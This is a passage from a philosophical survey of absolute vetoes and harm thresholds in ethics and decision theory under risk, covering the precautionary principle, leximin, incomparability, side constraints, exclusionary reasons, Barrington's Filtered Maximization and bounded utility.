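Harm thresholds also matter in public policy. Under the precautionary principle, as governments adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics have argued that no coherent decision rule can capture the principle. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023) replied by modelling it as a ranking by pairs.

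Stefánsson sets out the model in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Avoiding catastrophe comes first in the model, just as avoiding bankruptcy comes first for Chipman's investor who fears ruin, so ordinary costs and benefits only break ties. The harm threshold determines which outcomes count as catastrophes.

Stefánsson argues that the model faces a trilemma. If the threshold is precise, a tiny difference in harm has extreme effects. If it is vague, the model either permits people to choose in a circle or leaves them with no permissible option.

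His main example is a government deciding, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, whether to lock down the economy. Its economic advisers agree on how many billions of dollars staying open would gain. Its health experts agree that staying open would put at most *x* − 1 additional patients in intensive care, and the official threshold for a catastrophe is *x*. The government is about to conclude that the gain justifies the harm when another health expert arrives. He is controversial, and everyone trusts him less than the other experts, but he predicts *x* patients and there is some chance that he is right. According to the model, no economic gain could now justify staying open.

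This makes sense only if the difference between *x* − 1 and *x* patients is extremely important. Stefánsson considers the possibility that hospitals can treat exactly *x* − 1 patients, so that one more would force doctors to choose whom to treat. But even then only one patient goes without care, and the patients' average chance of being that person is just 1 in *x*. This hardly explains why money could compensate for one risk but not for the other.

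When discussing which Covid patients to treat, Steel and Bartha suggest that each death might count as a catastrophe. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number of deaths as the threshold, and Stefánsson finds it more plausible than a higher threshold. But he denies that a single death is a catastrophe from a whole society's point of view. The suggestion also makes the model much stricter, since no economic gain could then justify any increase in the expected number of deaths.

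Letting the badness of risking each extra patient rise steeply until it becomes infinite at *x* doesn't help either. A large enough benefit could still justify any gamble that risks *x* − 1 patients, but no benefit could justify one that risks *x*.

### Vague thresholds

A more natural response is that the threshold is vague. Just as nobody becomes bald by losing a single hair, perhaps adding one more patient never turns a bad outcome into a catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that this view leads to a cycle.

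Suppose that 100 patients in intensive care would clearly not be a catastrophe and 10,000 clearly would. Policy 0 allows at most 100 patients. Policy 1 allows one more and brings a large extra economic gain, policy 2 allows another with a further gain, and so on up to policy 9,900. If one more patient never turns an ordinary harm into a catastrophe, some finite gain is enough to justify each step. The government should therefore choose policy 1 over policy 0, policy 2 over policy 1, and eventually policy 9,900 over policy 9,899. But policy 9,900 risks a clear catastrophe and policy 0 doesn't, so the government should choose policy 0 over policy 9,900, whatever the total gain.

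A defender can break the cycle by saying that, for some of these steps, it is indeterminate whether the gain justifies the extra patient. She then has to say what the government may do when the two policies in such a step are its only options. If it may choose either, it may go round the whole cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option. If what it may choose is also indeterminate, she has to answer the same question again.

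Stefánsson thinks the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies themselves, not on what the government has already committed itself to. He therefore rejects the argument that the permissive answer is harmless because a government that remembers its earlier choices could refuse to complete the circle.

### All-or-nothing catastrophes

The lockdown example depends on a harm that comes in degrees, but human extinction, ecosystem collapse or the crossing of a climatic tipping point may be all-or-nothing. Stefánsson accepts, for the sake of argument, that almost going extinct might differ in kind from going extinct. A sceptic could reply that extinction is also a matter of degree, because what matters is how many people will ever live.

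Even if the line between extinction and lesser harms is sharp, the probability of extinction comes in degrees. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the lawsuits. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right to let the experiment go ahead, even though they couldn't be absolutely certain that Rössler was wrong. If Rössler's arguments raised the probability of extinction at all, the model required CERN to abandon the experiment, however valuable it was. Ignoring risks below some threshold would only move the trilemma from the size of the harm to its probability. Stefánsson makes the same objection to the thresholds that Lee-Stronach and Smith propose.

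Bartha and DesRoches also defend their model on practical grounds. Officials often can't work out the probabilities and utilities precisely enough to calculate expected utilities, and the model gives them a simple way to justify precaution. They also claim that it accurately describes how people reason about precaution in real cases. Stefánsson concedes that officials who use it might make better decisions than those who attempt a full cost-benefit analysis.

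This defence would work equally well if catastrophes were very bad, but only finitely so, and the benefits officials actually consider were always too small to outweigh them. It therefore doesn't depend on the claim that no finite benefit could justify the risk. Steel and Bartha themselves say the model may be a good enough approximation even if it is not quite right in theory.

### Large sacrifices and slight benefits

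Another approach compares what one person stands to lose with what each of the others stands to gain, so it does not need to fix the size of a vetoed harm in advance. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, no matter how many people are watching.

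In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (2023, revised 2025), Sakamoto studies a strong ban on imposing great sacrifices for slight benefits to many. For every gain to one person, the ban requires that there be some smaller loss that society may impose on any number of others to secure that gain, as long as they remain better off than she is. He combines this ban with three standard axioms.

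- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being.
- Strong Pareto: a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
- Replication invariance: if we copy everyone in two distributions the same number of times, the comparison between the distributions stays the same.

He proves that, for populations of equal size, the only transitive ranking that meets all these conditions is leximin. Leximin is a lexical ranking of positions in society, starting with the worst-off. The better distribution is the one whose worst-off person is better off. If there is a tie, leximin compares the second-worst-off, and so on.

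A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that one person's gain of 1 unit justifies a loss of 0.001 units to each of any number of better-off people. Consider 80,000 copies of a two-person society, with one person at a level of 10 and the other at 100. We can raise one of the poor people from 10 to 11 by taking 0.001 units from each of the 80,000 rich people. If we do this once for every poor person, all the poor end up at 11, and each rich person loses 80 units and ends up at 20. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point. By replication invariance, the same holds for the original society of two, so taking 80 units from the better-off person to give 1 unit to the other is at least as good as leaving things as they are.

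The same argument works for a gain of any size, so a principle against large sacrifices for slight benefits requires such sacrifices whenever the beneficiary is worst off. It may not even protect Jones. If he remains better off than some poor viewer even while he suffers the shocks, leximin favours finishing the match for that viewer's slight enjoyment.

Sakamoto considers limiting the ban to gains for people below a poverty line and losses for people above a second, higher line. Leximin is then no longer the only possible ranking. But these lines raise Stefánsson's problem again, since a tiny difference in someone's well-being can determine whether the ban protects her.

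The other option is to drop replication invariance. One of Sakamoto's rules scores a society by taking 0.8 times average well-being and subtracting 0.2 times the total amount by which people fall below the poverty line. Suppose the line is at 0 and one person in a very large society falls from 0 to −100. This lowers the score by about 20. If everyone else gains 1 unit, their gains add less than 0.8 to the score, so no number of people with such small gains can make up for her loss. But if everyone else gains 100 units, their gains add almost 80, and the sacrifice counts as an improvement.

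Sakamoto calls this society Omelas and considers the verdict unacceptable. The rule's verdict also depends on the size of the society. With five copies of Omelas and the same weights, five people fall to −100, which subtracts about 100 points, while the others' gains still add only about 80. The sacrifice is now wrong under the rule, although the proportion of victims and the size of each person's gain or loss are the same.

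### The same problem for finite values

Thornley argues that these difficulties are not a good reason to give up the ranking and assign torture a large finite disvalue, because views without a ranking also have to draw a sharp line. His argument concerns population ethics, which asks how good it is for people with various kinds of lives to exist. On an Archimedean view, for any number of wonderful lives, a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and one reason for ranking lives by pairs is to avoid it.

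Even an Archimedean thinks that no number of bad lives is better than a single good one. If we start with a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its sufferings, and add pain one second at a time, the life eventually becomes bad. If transitivity, separability and completeness hold, this series contains two neighbouring lives such that any number of the first is better than any number of the second. A single second of pain has turned a good life into one that isn't good, which Thornley says "seems absurd".

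An Archimedean could give up completeness and say that a range of lives are not good, bad or exactly neutral. Adding one of these in-between lives to a population makes it neither better nor worse, but the two populations aren't equally good either. Thornley shows that, strangely, some number of in-between lives is then neither worse than Heaven nor better than Hell. The argument assumes that if one of two incomparable populations is slightly improved, adding enough in-between lives to the other keeps them incomparable. It starts with a population of many in-between lives and an empty one, which are incomparable. Each step slightly improves a life in the first population and adds enough in-between lives to the second to keep the two incomparable. Eventually the lives in the first are good, and numerous enough to be better than Heaven. The second still contains only in-between lives, but it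 is not worse than Heaven, because it would then be worse than the first. Making the lives worse instead gives the corresponding result for Hell.

Thornley's argument shows that a sharp line is not by itself a reason to reject the ranking. But crossing the line matters more on the ranking than on a finite scale. On a finite scale, a life just above zero and a life just below it differ very little in value, so replacing one with the other changes the total significantly only when many lives are involved. On the ranking by pairs, a single replacement at the line matters more than any number of headaches. Both an Archimedean and a defender of the ranking have to explain how one second can determine whether a life is above or below zero, but the defender also has to explain why so much depends on that second.

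### Incomparable harms

Someone who keeps the ranking can also respond that no pain in the series is definitely the last one above the line. Mozaffar Qizilbash seems to argue that serious illness outranks non-serious illness, but that no illness has to outrank a slightly milder one, because "serious" is vague. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz reply that vagueness does not remove the jump, because on common theories of vagueness some harm still outranks the next milder one, even if there is no fact about which harm it is. Nebel thinks we can accept this, as we do with the word "bald".

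Nebel's main proposal is that some harms are incomparable. He imagines a prisoner who faces many years of torture. We can either spare her a few hours of it or relieve the minor headaches of *n* other people. He thinks we may do either if *n* is large enough. But if we could spare her a whole year, it would be wrong to relieve the headaches instead, however many there were.

To model this, Nebel gives each outcome one score for important matters, such as agony, and another for trivial ones, such as headaches. One outcome is better if its important score is higher by more than a fixed amount, Δ, whatever the trivial scores are. If the difference is smaller and the trivial scores favour the other outcome, the two are incomparable, and we may choose either. In this simple form, relieving a single headache would make it permissible to leave the prisoner in agony for those few hours. Nebel therefore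 adds a second threshold, so that a very small trivial gain doesn't count against an important one.

For harms smaller than Δ, some finite *b* can therefore make the option in the standard case permissible, though no *b* makes it better than the alternative. For larger harms, no finite *b* makes it permissible. If Δ is precise, one extra second of torture can still determine whether any finite *b* could make the option permissible.

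Handfield and Rabinowicz also object that ordinary incomparability doesn't behave like this. Thornley gives the example of two job contracts, one for 40 hours a week and one for 39 hours and 59 minutes. If the pay is the same, the longer week is worse. Raising the pay for the longer week might make the two contracts incomparable, but a big enough raise would make the longer week better. In Nebel's case, relieving more headaches can make the options incomparable but can never make relieving headaches the better choice. Rabinowicz has since argued that such cases are less strange if we understand incomparability in terms of which preferences are permissible. It might be reasonable to prefer relieving many headaches, but also reasonable to prefer sparing the prisoner however many headaches could be relieved.

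## Vetoes that remove options or comparisons before weighing

A defender of vetoes could also treat the veto as a rule about choice rather than a ranking of harms. The agent first removes the options that break the rule and then chooses the best of those that remain. If the option in the standard case is certain to kill someone, she removes it before she considers *b*, so she doesn't need to decide whether enough headaches would be worse than a death.

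### Constraints and goals

Nozick's side constraints are the best-known rules of this kind. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates them with a sheriff who can save ten people from a mob by executing one innocent man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a "utilitarianism of rights", which makes respect for rights part of the good that people should maximise. This view favours the execution, as does the ranking by pairs if each wrongful killing counts as −1 in the first entry. A side constraint removes the execution from the sheriff's options. Refusing remains an option because the mob, not the sheriff, would then do the killing.

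A ranking could approximate the constraint by counting only the agent's own killings. The sheriff then scores −1 for the execution and 0 for refusing. But suppose a man has poisoned five people and can get the antidote only by killing a sixth. Killing the sixth would minimise his own killings, but a side constraint forbids it. To match the constraint, the score would have to count only killings that the agent commits through the act she is now choosing. It would then no longer measure how good the outcome is.

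Samuel Scheffler found such rules puzzling because, if killing is so objectionable, it seems irrational to forbid a killing that would prevent several others. A defender of side constraints can answer that this puzzle assumes killing is wrong because killings are bad events to be minimized, and she can reject that assumption. She must still explain what does make killing wrong and why no amount of good can lift the ban. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If Arneson is right, Nozick's arguments may show only that rights resist trade-offs up to a point, which a large finite *D* would also explain.

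### Excluding reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a veto on reasons instead of options. His "exclusionary reason" is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, discusses Raz's example of Colin, who has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding on the boy's education. If Colin chooses a private school, he can't afford to leave his job and write the book he longs to write. That is a genuine reason against the private school, but his promise excludes it.

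Whether a reason is excluded depends on its kind, not its weight. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when a neighbour invites her to brunch. The promise excludes the pleasures of the brunch as reasons. But it doesn't exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, which may defeat the promise. So if all *b* units of benefit are pleasures of the excluded kind, adding more of them doesn't help override the promise, though a benefit of another kind may be enough.

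Even then, the veto doesn't remove the option. As Heuer explains Raz's view, the excluded reasons keep their force, and the agent is subject to two separate requirements: to do what the balance of all her ordinary reasons supports, and not to be guided by the excluded ones. If the brunch is the better choice overall, going satisfies the first requirement, and it violates the second only if she goes for the food or the company.

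Kiesewetter uses the possibility of meeting both requirements to defend the view that people ought to do whatever they have most reason to do. Suppose Colin has most reason to choose the state school. If he can choose it without acting for an excluded reason, the exclusion is no objection to his choosing it. If he can't, Kiesewetter argues, the exclusionary reason must be defeated. The exclusionary reason therefore doesn't make the best-supported option wrong in either case.

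Other critics doubt that exclusion is absolute. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues that weightier reasons can defeat a legitimate authority's directive even if the directive excludes them. If so, a large enough *b* could override the veto. According to *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely hard to find, and exclusion in any weaker sense looks just like weight.

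Colin's promise shows why the objection is hard to answer. Suppose the private school would bankrupt the family instead of delaying a book. Many people would say that Colin may then take the bankruptcy into account. A defender could reply that the promise never covered bankruptcy. But if the promise stops Colin from considering small burdens on the parents and not ruinous ones, then some finite burden is large enough for him to consider.

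### A filter is not a ranking

Filters and lexical rankings both rule out a certain killing for any finite benefit, but they can favor different options under risk. Suppose option X has a 0.02% risk of killing someone and a benefit of 10, while option Y has a 0.01% risk and no benefit. Assume for now that the agent compares options that pass the filter only by their benefits.

| Rule | Option X | Option Y | Choice |
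|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by pairs | (−0.0002, 10) | (−0.0001, 0) | Y |
| Filter at 0.05% | Stays | Stays | X |
| Filter at 0.015% | Removed | Stays | Y |
| Filter at 0.005% | Removed | Removed | None |

Under the ranking, Y is better because its risk is lower. With the filter at 0.05%, both risks are acceptable, so the choice depends on benefit. With the filter at 0.015%, the result is the same as under the ranking, but only because the limit lies between the two risks.

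The last row is a forced choice, in which every option breaks the rule. The agent might conclude that whatever she does is wrong. That conclusion is faithful to the rule but doesn't help her choose, and it wouldn't even if Y's risk were 0.01% and X's were 99%.

She could instead choose Y, which has the smallest risk. In forced choices the filter then becomes a lexical ranking and is just as fanatical, since she would have to reject a very slightly riskier option even if it cured billions of headaches.

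Or she could give a killing a finite disvalue *D* whenever the filter removes every option. With benefits measured in the same units, X is better than Y if 0.0001*D* is less than 10, which means *D* is less than 100,000. This avoids fanaticism but removes the veto when every option is dangerous. If her only choices were a 0.01% risk of killing someone and a certain killing, enough benefit would justify the certain killing, though adding a harmless third option would forbid it again.

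She could also relax the limit step by step until at least one option passes. If she doubles the limit from 0.005% to 0.01%, only Y passes. If she multiplies it by five, to 0.025%, both pass and she chooses X. The result depends on the size of the steps, which she would need to justify separately.

In *Absolutist AI*, a paper on building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, Barrington (2023) proposes that the agent round each option's expected violations to the nearest multiple of some unit and break ties by expected value. If the unit is 0.05 percentage points, risks of 60% and 60.01% both round to 60%, so the billions of headaches can determine the choice. X and Y both round to zero, so the agent chooses X. Because each option has its own rounded score, the rule avoids the cycles that arise when an agent treats any two nearly equal risks as tied.

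But the results depend heavily on where the rounding points fall. A benefit can outweigh the difference between risks of 0.026% and 0.074%, because both round to 0.05%, but no benefit can outweigh the much smaller difference between 0.024% and 0.026%, because they round to 0 and 0.05%. Barrington accepts that any absolute limit produces such jumps, since an agent who always let benefits justify extra risk would be maximising expected value.

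### What a veto has to achieve under risk

Lee-Stronach states five conditions that an absolutist theory should meet.

- Action Guidance: every act with moral properties is either permissible or impermissible.
- Permissible Risk: some acts are permissible even though they might violate a constraint.
- Impermissible Risk: some acts are absolutely impermissible even though they might not violate one.
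- Moral Equivalence: morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations are equally permissible.
- Moral Dominance: if one of two acts is less wrongful and otherwise equally good, it alone is permissible when the agent has to choose between them.

He first considers theories in which the veto's application to an act depends only on the act's prospect, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and not on which other acts are available. To satisfy both conditions on risk, such a theory needs a limit, but the limit could apply to the expected number of violations or some other statistical measure instead of the probability of a violation.

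His Proposition 1 shows that these theories can't satisfy the first four conditions together. Permissible risks can add up to an impermissible one, so the same conduct is permissible when we describe it as many acts and impermissible when we describe it as one. The proof also assumes separability, which here means that each moral property of an act contributes the same amount whatever other properties the act has. A theorist who denies this can say that a series of risks has moral properties that the individual risks lack, but she then has to explain where those properties come from.

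Proposition 2 doesn't need separability. Suppose the limit is 0.005%, and the only options are a 0.02% and a 0.01% risk of killing someone, with equal benefits. According to Moral Dominance, the smaller risk is permissible. But it is above the limit, so a theory that applies the limit to each act in isolation forbids it. Combined with Moral Dominance, the theory implies that the same act is both permissible and impermissible.

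A filter with a special rule for forced choices avoids this contradiction, because the rule compares the options with each other. If the rule selects the option with the smallest risk, and the agent also counts risk when she compares acceptable options, the filter satisfies Moral Dominance. The filter is still subject to Proposition 1 if its limit applies to each act separately.

The lexical ranking satisfies all five conditions, according to Proposition 4. It gives every act a verdict and always ranks less wrongful acts above more wrongful ones. Acts with the same properties get the same score however we describe them.

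This result supports the ranking less than it seems to, because Permissible Risk requires only that some risky act be permissible in some situation. The ranking meets this condition because an agent whose options are all risky may take the least risky one. But it still forbids ordinary risks such as driving when a safer option exists, which was Jackson and Smith's original complaint about absolutism. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that such a strict hierarchy needs a justification.

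### Whether wrongdoing cancels the good

Lee-Stronach's justification is that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. On this view, if a society secures its future happiness by torturing a child, the torture removes some or all of the moral value of making people happy, so there may be nothing left to weigh against it. He finds a precedent in Kant, who made a good will the condition of every other good, even happiness. Lee-Stronach argues that the lexical ranking follows if wrongdoing cancels all of the value of doing good, and that a bounded scale results if it cancels only part.

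One objection is that the citizens are just as happy whatever happened to the child. Lee-Stronach can grant this because his view is about agents. On his view, the agent's beneficence loses value, but the citizens' welfare can remain as good for them as before.

But complete cancellation and the lexical ranking differ when the options are equally wrongful. Suppose an agent has to torture a child whichever option she takes, and one option would also relieve a million headaches. The lexical ranking places (−1, 1,000,000) above (−1, 0), so she should relieve the headaches. If wrongdoing cancelled all the good, both options would score (−1, 0), and she could leave a million people in pain for no reason. The lexical ranking is clearly better here. Lee-Stronach himself lets the good break ties between equally rightful acts, so on his account wrongdoing can't reduce the good's value to zero.

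Risk creates another problem, because the theory has to specify when the good loses its value. One possibility is that it does so only if the violation actually occurs. In the standard case, the option's benefits then count with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected value is

(1 − *p*)*bu* − *pD*.

This is above zero whenever *b* is greater than *pD*/((1 − *p*)*u*). If the violation is certain, there is no good left to count, but at any lower probability some finite *b* is enough. If *D*/*u* is 1,000, the minimum is 1,000*p*/(1 − *p*) headaches, the same as in the earlier example of a veto on certainty alone. Someone who believes in complete cancellation can therefore still accept a 99.9% risk of torturing a child if the benefit is large enough.

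Alternatively, any risk of violation might cancel the good, even if nothing goes wrong. The option then scores −*pD* at every positive *p*, and no benefit can justify the drive to the pharmacy. Conditional value can produce either result, so it doesn't explain why the veto should apply to some risks and not others. It provides a reason for the ranking, but the theorist still has to add separate rules for risk and ties.

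Barrington gives a reason for absolute prohibitions that leaves the value of the good unchanged. If an AI system calculates that killing millions of people would be best, the system is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. Prohibiting such acts should therefore improve its behaviour, even if some finite benefit could justify one in principle. In one design Barrington suggests, a "maximizer" proposes acts and a "vetoer" refuses to carry out those with unacceptable risks. This practical case for a filter is strongest for acts that are almost never right.

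### Filtered Maximization

In his thesis, Barrington develops the idea of excluding options into a theory he calls "Filtered Maximization". He wants it to meet five requirements.

1. No ordinary benefit can justify a large enough risk of violating a duty.
2. Ordinary benefits can justify a small enough risk.
3. More severe violations count for more.
4. More probable violations count for more.
5. Higher-ranking duties take precedence over lower-ranking ones.

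The theory gives each outcome two scores. The "duty value" measures only how far the agent upholds or violates her duties, while the overall value also includes ordinary gains and losses. The agent removes every option whose expected duty value is below a fixed limit, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected overall value.

In Barrington's examples, Gary is deciding how to get to work. If each killing has a duty value of −10 million and the limit is −1,000, a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person is exactly at the limit. The table uses illustrative risks for four of Gary's cars.

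| Car | Risk | Expected duty value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe car | 1 in 1,000 of killing one person | −10,000 | Removed |
| Ordinary safe car | 1 in 1 million of killing one person | −10 | Stays |
| Car wired to the world's nuclear weapons | 1 in 1 million of killing 8 billion people | −80 billion | Removed |
| Self-driving car | 1 in 10 billion of killing one person | −0.001 | Stays |

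The filter removes the nuclear car because severity counts as well as probability, but it leaves both the safe car and the self-driving car. If those two are otherwise alike, Gary prefers the self-driving car because possible killings also reduce overall value.

On these figures, a trip with a risk of 1 in 1 million is better than staying at home only if its benefit is more than 10 units. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the benefit must be more than 1,000 units. At any higher risk, no benefit is enough.

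For the fifth requirement, Barrington uses several filters in order of rank. Suppose the duty not to kill comes first, the duty to save lives second and money last. The first filter covers only killings. The second covers killings and lives saved together, so that a higher duty still counts when the agent assesses a lower one. Duties of the same rank can be traded against each other. If lying has a duty value of −100 and helping a murderer has a duty value of −100,000, someone might lie to Kant's murderer to prevent a risk of just over 1 in 1,000 that he finds his victim.

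However, saving lives takes precedence over money only when the filters apply, not in the final comparison. Suppose one of Gary's cars removes so much carbon from the air that each trip saves a life, but it costs a dollar more to drive. Barrington values a life saved at 1 million units and a dollar at 1. If both cars pass the filters, Gary should pay the dollar. But if the cleaner car cost $2 million more, he should keep the money and let the person die, because overall value decides between the remaining options. Only a filter that happened to rule out the cheaper car but not the cleaner one could prevent this.

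The theory also breaks some standard principles of rational choice. Barrington says that it satisfies continuity, because the agent will take some risks of violating her duty and refuse others. This is true if continuity only requires that some gambles between the best and worst outcomes are better than the middle one and others are worse. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom requires a gamble that is exactly as good as the middle outcome. A trip with a benefit of 5,000 units is clearly better than staying at home if its risk is 1 in 10,000, but forbidden if its risk is any higher, so there is no risk at which the two are equally good.

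Independence fails too, as Barrington shows with two options and a 5% limit on the risk of killing one person. Option A has a 94% chance of a good outcome, a 4% chance of a disaster that the agent would not be to blame for, and a 2% chance that she kills someone. Option B has the same 94% chance of a good outcome and a 6% chance that she kills someone, so the filter removes it. Suppose she then learns that the 2% possibility in which both options lead to a killing will not occur. A now carries no risk of killing and B's risk falls to about 4.1%, so both survive. If the disaster is bad enough, she should switch to B, even though the possibility she ruled out was the same under both options. Barrington thinks absolutists should expect this, since shared possibilities can push the total risk over the limit.

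In a stranger case, an agent aims a revolver at a woman called Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded, and a 1% risk of killing her counts as acceptable. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill Amber but save a great many other people. If an empty chamber is next, firing would only frighten her. An agent who knew which chamber was next would have to hold fire either way, because the veto rules out killing Amber and frightening her is pointless. An agent who doesn't know should fire if enough lives are at stake. Barrington sees arguments on both sides. The veto doesn't apply to a 1% risk, and the agent has a strong reason to take it, but she knows that she would have to hold fire if she were fully informed.

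He finds randomising harder to defend. Suppose 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, and firing the empty one would save a vast number of people. The filter forbids pulling the trigger. But if the agent tosses seven coins and fires only if they all land heads, the risk of killing Amber falls to about 0.8%, which is acceptable. A large enough benefit can therefore justify a lottery over an act that no benefit could justify directly. The plan also fails after the last toss unless a machine fires the gun, because if all seven coins land heads, the agent again faces a 99% risk of killing Amber and the filter forbids shooting.

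### Blocking a comparison

The vetoes described so far remove an option or a reason. In outranking methods, which analysts use for decisions with several criteria, the veto applies to the comparison between two options. One option outranks another if there is enough support for judging it at least as good. But in the ELECTRE methods, a criterion can have a veto threshold. If an option falls far enough behind another on that criterion, it doesn't outrank the other, however well it does on the rest.

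Fernández, Navarro and Solares (2021), in *A Theoretical Look at Ordinal Classification Methods Based on Reference Sets*, give an example with four equally weighted criteria. An option needs 75% support to outrank another, and only the fourth criterion has a veto, with a threshold of 3 points. They compare an option scoring (1, 4, 4, 7) with a reference option scoring (4, 4, 4, 4). Each is at least as good as the other on three criteria, so each has 75% support. The first option outranks the reference option because its 3-point deficit is on the first criterion, which has no veto. The reference option is 3 points behind on the fourth criterion, so the veto stops it from outranking the first.

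With other scores, neither option outranks the other. Suppose the fourth criterion is safety, a new road plan scores (9, 9, 9, 2), and the existing road scores (5, 5, 5, 6). The plan is better on three criteria, but it is 4 points behind on safety, so the veto blocks the judgment that it is at least as good. The existing road is better only on safety, which gives it 25% support, too little to outrank the plan. Fernández and colleagues call such options incomparable. The two would remain incomparable even if the plan's first three scores rose from 9 to 9,000.

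No amount of benefit on the other criteria can therefore make the plan better than the existing road, but the veto doesn't make it worse than the existing road either. If the agent may choose any option that no other option beats, she may choose the plan even for a small benefit. A plan that scored (5, 5, 5, 2) would lose to the existing road, which is at least as good on every criterion. But if the plan gained one point on two of the first three criteria, the existing road's support would fall to 50% and the two would be incomparable. To rule out the plan, the agent would need a further rule, such as refusing any option that doesn't outrank the status quo.

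A series of small changes can also get around the veto. Suppose each new plan, starting from the existing road, gives up 1 point of safety and gains 1 point on each of the other three criteria. The first plan scores (6, 6, 6, 5) and outranks the existing road, since it scores higher on three criteria and its loss of safety is well below 3 points. Each later plan outranks the one before it for the same reason. The fourth plan scores (9, 9, 9, 2), and it is the same plan the veto kept from outranking the existing road.

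## Finite weights and limits that act like vetoes

An ordinary score can also rule out an option whatever finite benefit it offers, without a second rank, a filter or a blocked comparison. This requires a ceiling on the total value of the benefits that is no higher than the disvalue of the vetoed event. Every utility stays finite, so continuity holds. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use such a ceiling to defend the priority of lives over headaches within orthodox expected utility theory. D. Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020), which Smith cites, belongs to the same line of work.

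### Benefits with a ceiling

Let averting *n* headaches be worth

2(1 − 1/2ⁿ).

The first headache averted is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, so the total never reaches 2. If a death has disvalue *D*, the agent may run a risk *p* of causing one as long as *pD* is no greater than the value of the headaches she averts. The table gives the highest risk she may run for two values of *D*.

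| Headaches averted | Total value | Highest risk if a death costs 2 | Highest risk if a death costs 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1.75 | 87.5% | 1.75 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1.998 | 99.9% | 1.998 in 10 million |
| Any number | Below 2 | Below 100% | Below 2 in 10 million |

If a death has a weight of 2, averting headaches never justifies a certain death, however many are averted, but averting a single headache justifies a risk of death of almost 50%. Any risk short of certainty is justified by averting a large enough finite number of headaches, so the veto again applies only to certain death.

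A weight of 10 million gives more sensible results. The drive to the pharmacy, with its 1 in 100 million risk, counts as a loss of 0.1, and curing one headache is worth 1. It takes five cured headaches to justify a risk of 1.9 in 10 million, and no number can justify a risk of 2 in 10 million or more. In general, with a ceiling of *C*, some finite *b* overrides the veto if and only if *p* is below *C*/*D*.

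The ratio *C*/*D* is a risk threshold, but the agent applies it without ignoring any outcome, so how she divides the outcomes makes no difference. In Barrington's illustration, a killing has a value of −10 million and ordinary benefits are capped at 1,000, so the threshold is 1 in 10,000. He finds that the theory meets all five of his requirements except the precedence of higher-ranking duties.

### The price of a ceiling

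The obvious objection is that people helped later count for less. Under the halving formula, relieving the twenty-first headache adds less than a millionth of the value of relieving the first, though both hurt equally. A formula that falls more slowly would only delay this problem, because equal gains would eventually add up to more than any ceiling.

A defender also has to decide which headaches to count. The table counts headaches that the agent averts, whereas Smith, who mentions the ceiling only to set it aside, counts headaches that people suffer. In Smith's version, one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and a death has −2. Suppose 20 people have headaches and the agent can cure ten of them. This is worth almost 2 by the table's method but only about 0.002 by Smith's, because ten headaches are nearly as bad as twenty, whereas curing the last one would be worth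 1. Suppose a death instead has a utility of −10 million. By Smith's method, the driver could no longer justify her trip to help one friend if 19 other people also had headaches. Counting only what she averts avoids this, but the value of a cure then depends on how much she has done and not only on how people end up.

The ceiling also affects choices in which nobody's life is at stake. Curing two headaches for certain is worth 1.5, which is more than a 75% chance of curing any number of headaches is worth. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it lets an agent pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They argue that timid theories have implausible implications for many kinds of goods.

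Repeated acts raise a further problem. Suppose the driver makes separate trips for different friends, each trip adds 0.1 expected deaths, and all the headaches she averts count towards one total. Averting the first four is worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but averting the fifth is worth only 0.0625, so she should leave the fifth friend in pain. If every trip starts a new count, she may drive for all of them, but then the total expected deaths can pass the threshold and keep growing without limit.

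Lee-Stronach works through this difficulty with an example about donations. Saving a life is worth 10, and curing headaches can never be worth more than that in total. A donor can spend $1,000 on mosquito nets that have a 1% chance of saving a life, or on curing headaches, which is worth about 5. The nets have an expected value of only 0.1, so she cures the headaches. Then she receives another $1,000. If her earlier cures count, a second donation for headaches adds only about 0.001 and she should buy the nets, but if they don't count, it adds 5 again.

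Neither answer works as a general rule. If every act starts a new count, paying the $1,000 in instalments does more good than paying it all at once, because each instalment begins with cures at full value. If nothing ever resets the count, headaches cured centuries ago reduce the value of helping someone today. Counting only the donor's own past cures narrows the problem, but it is still unclear why her old donations should make a new patient's headache less important.

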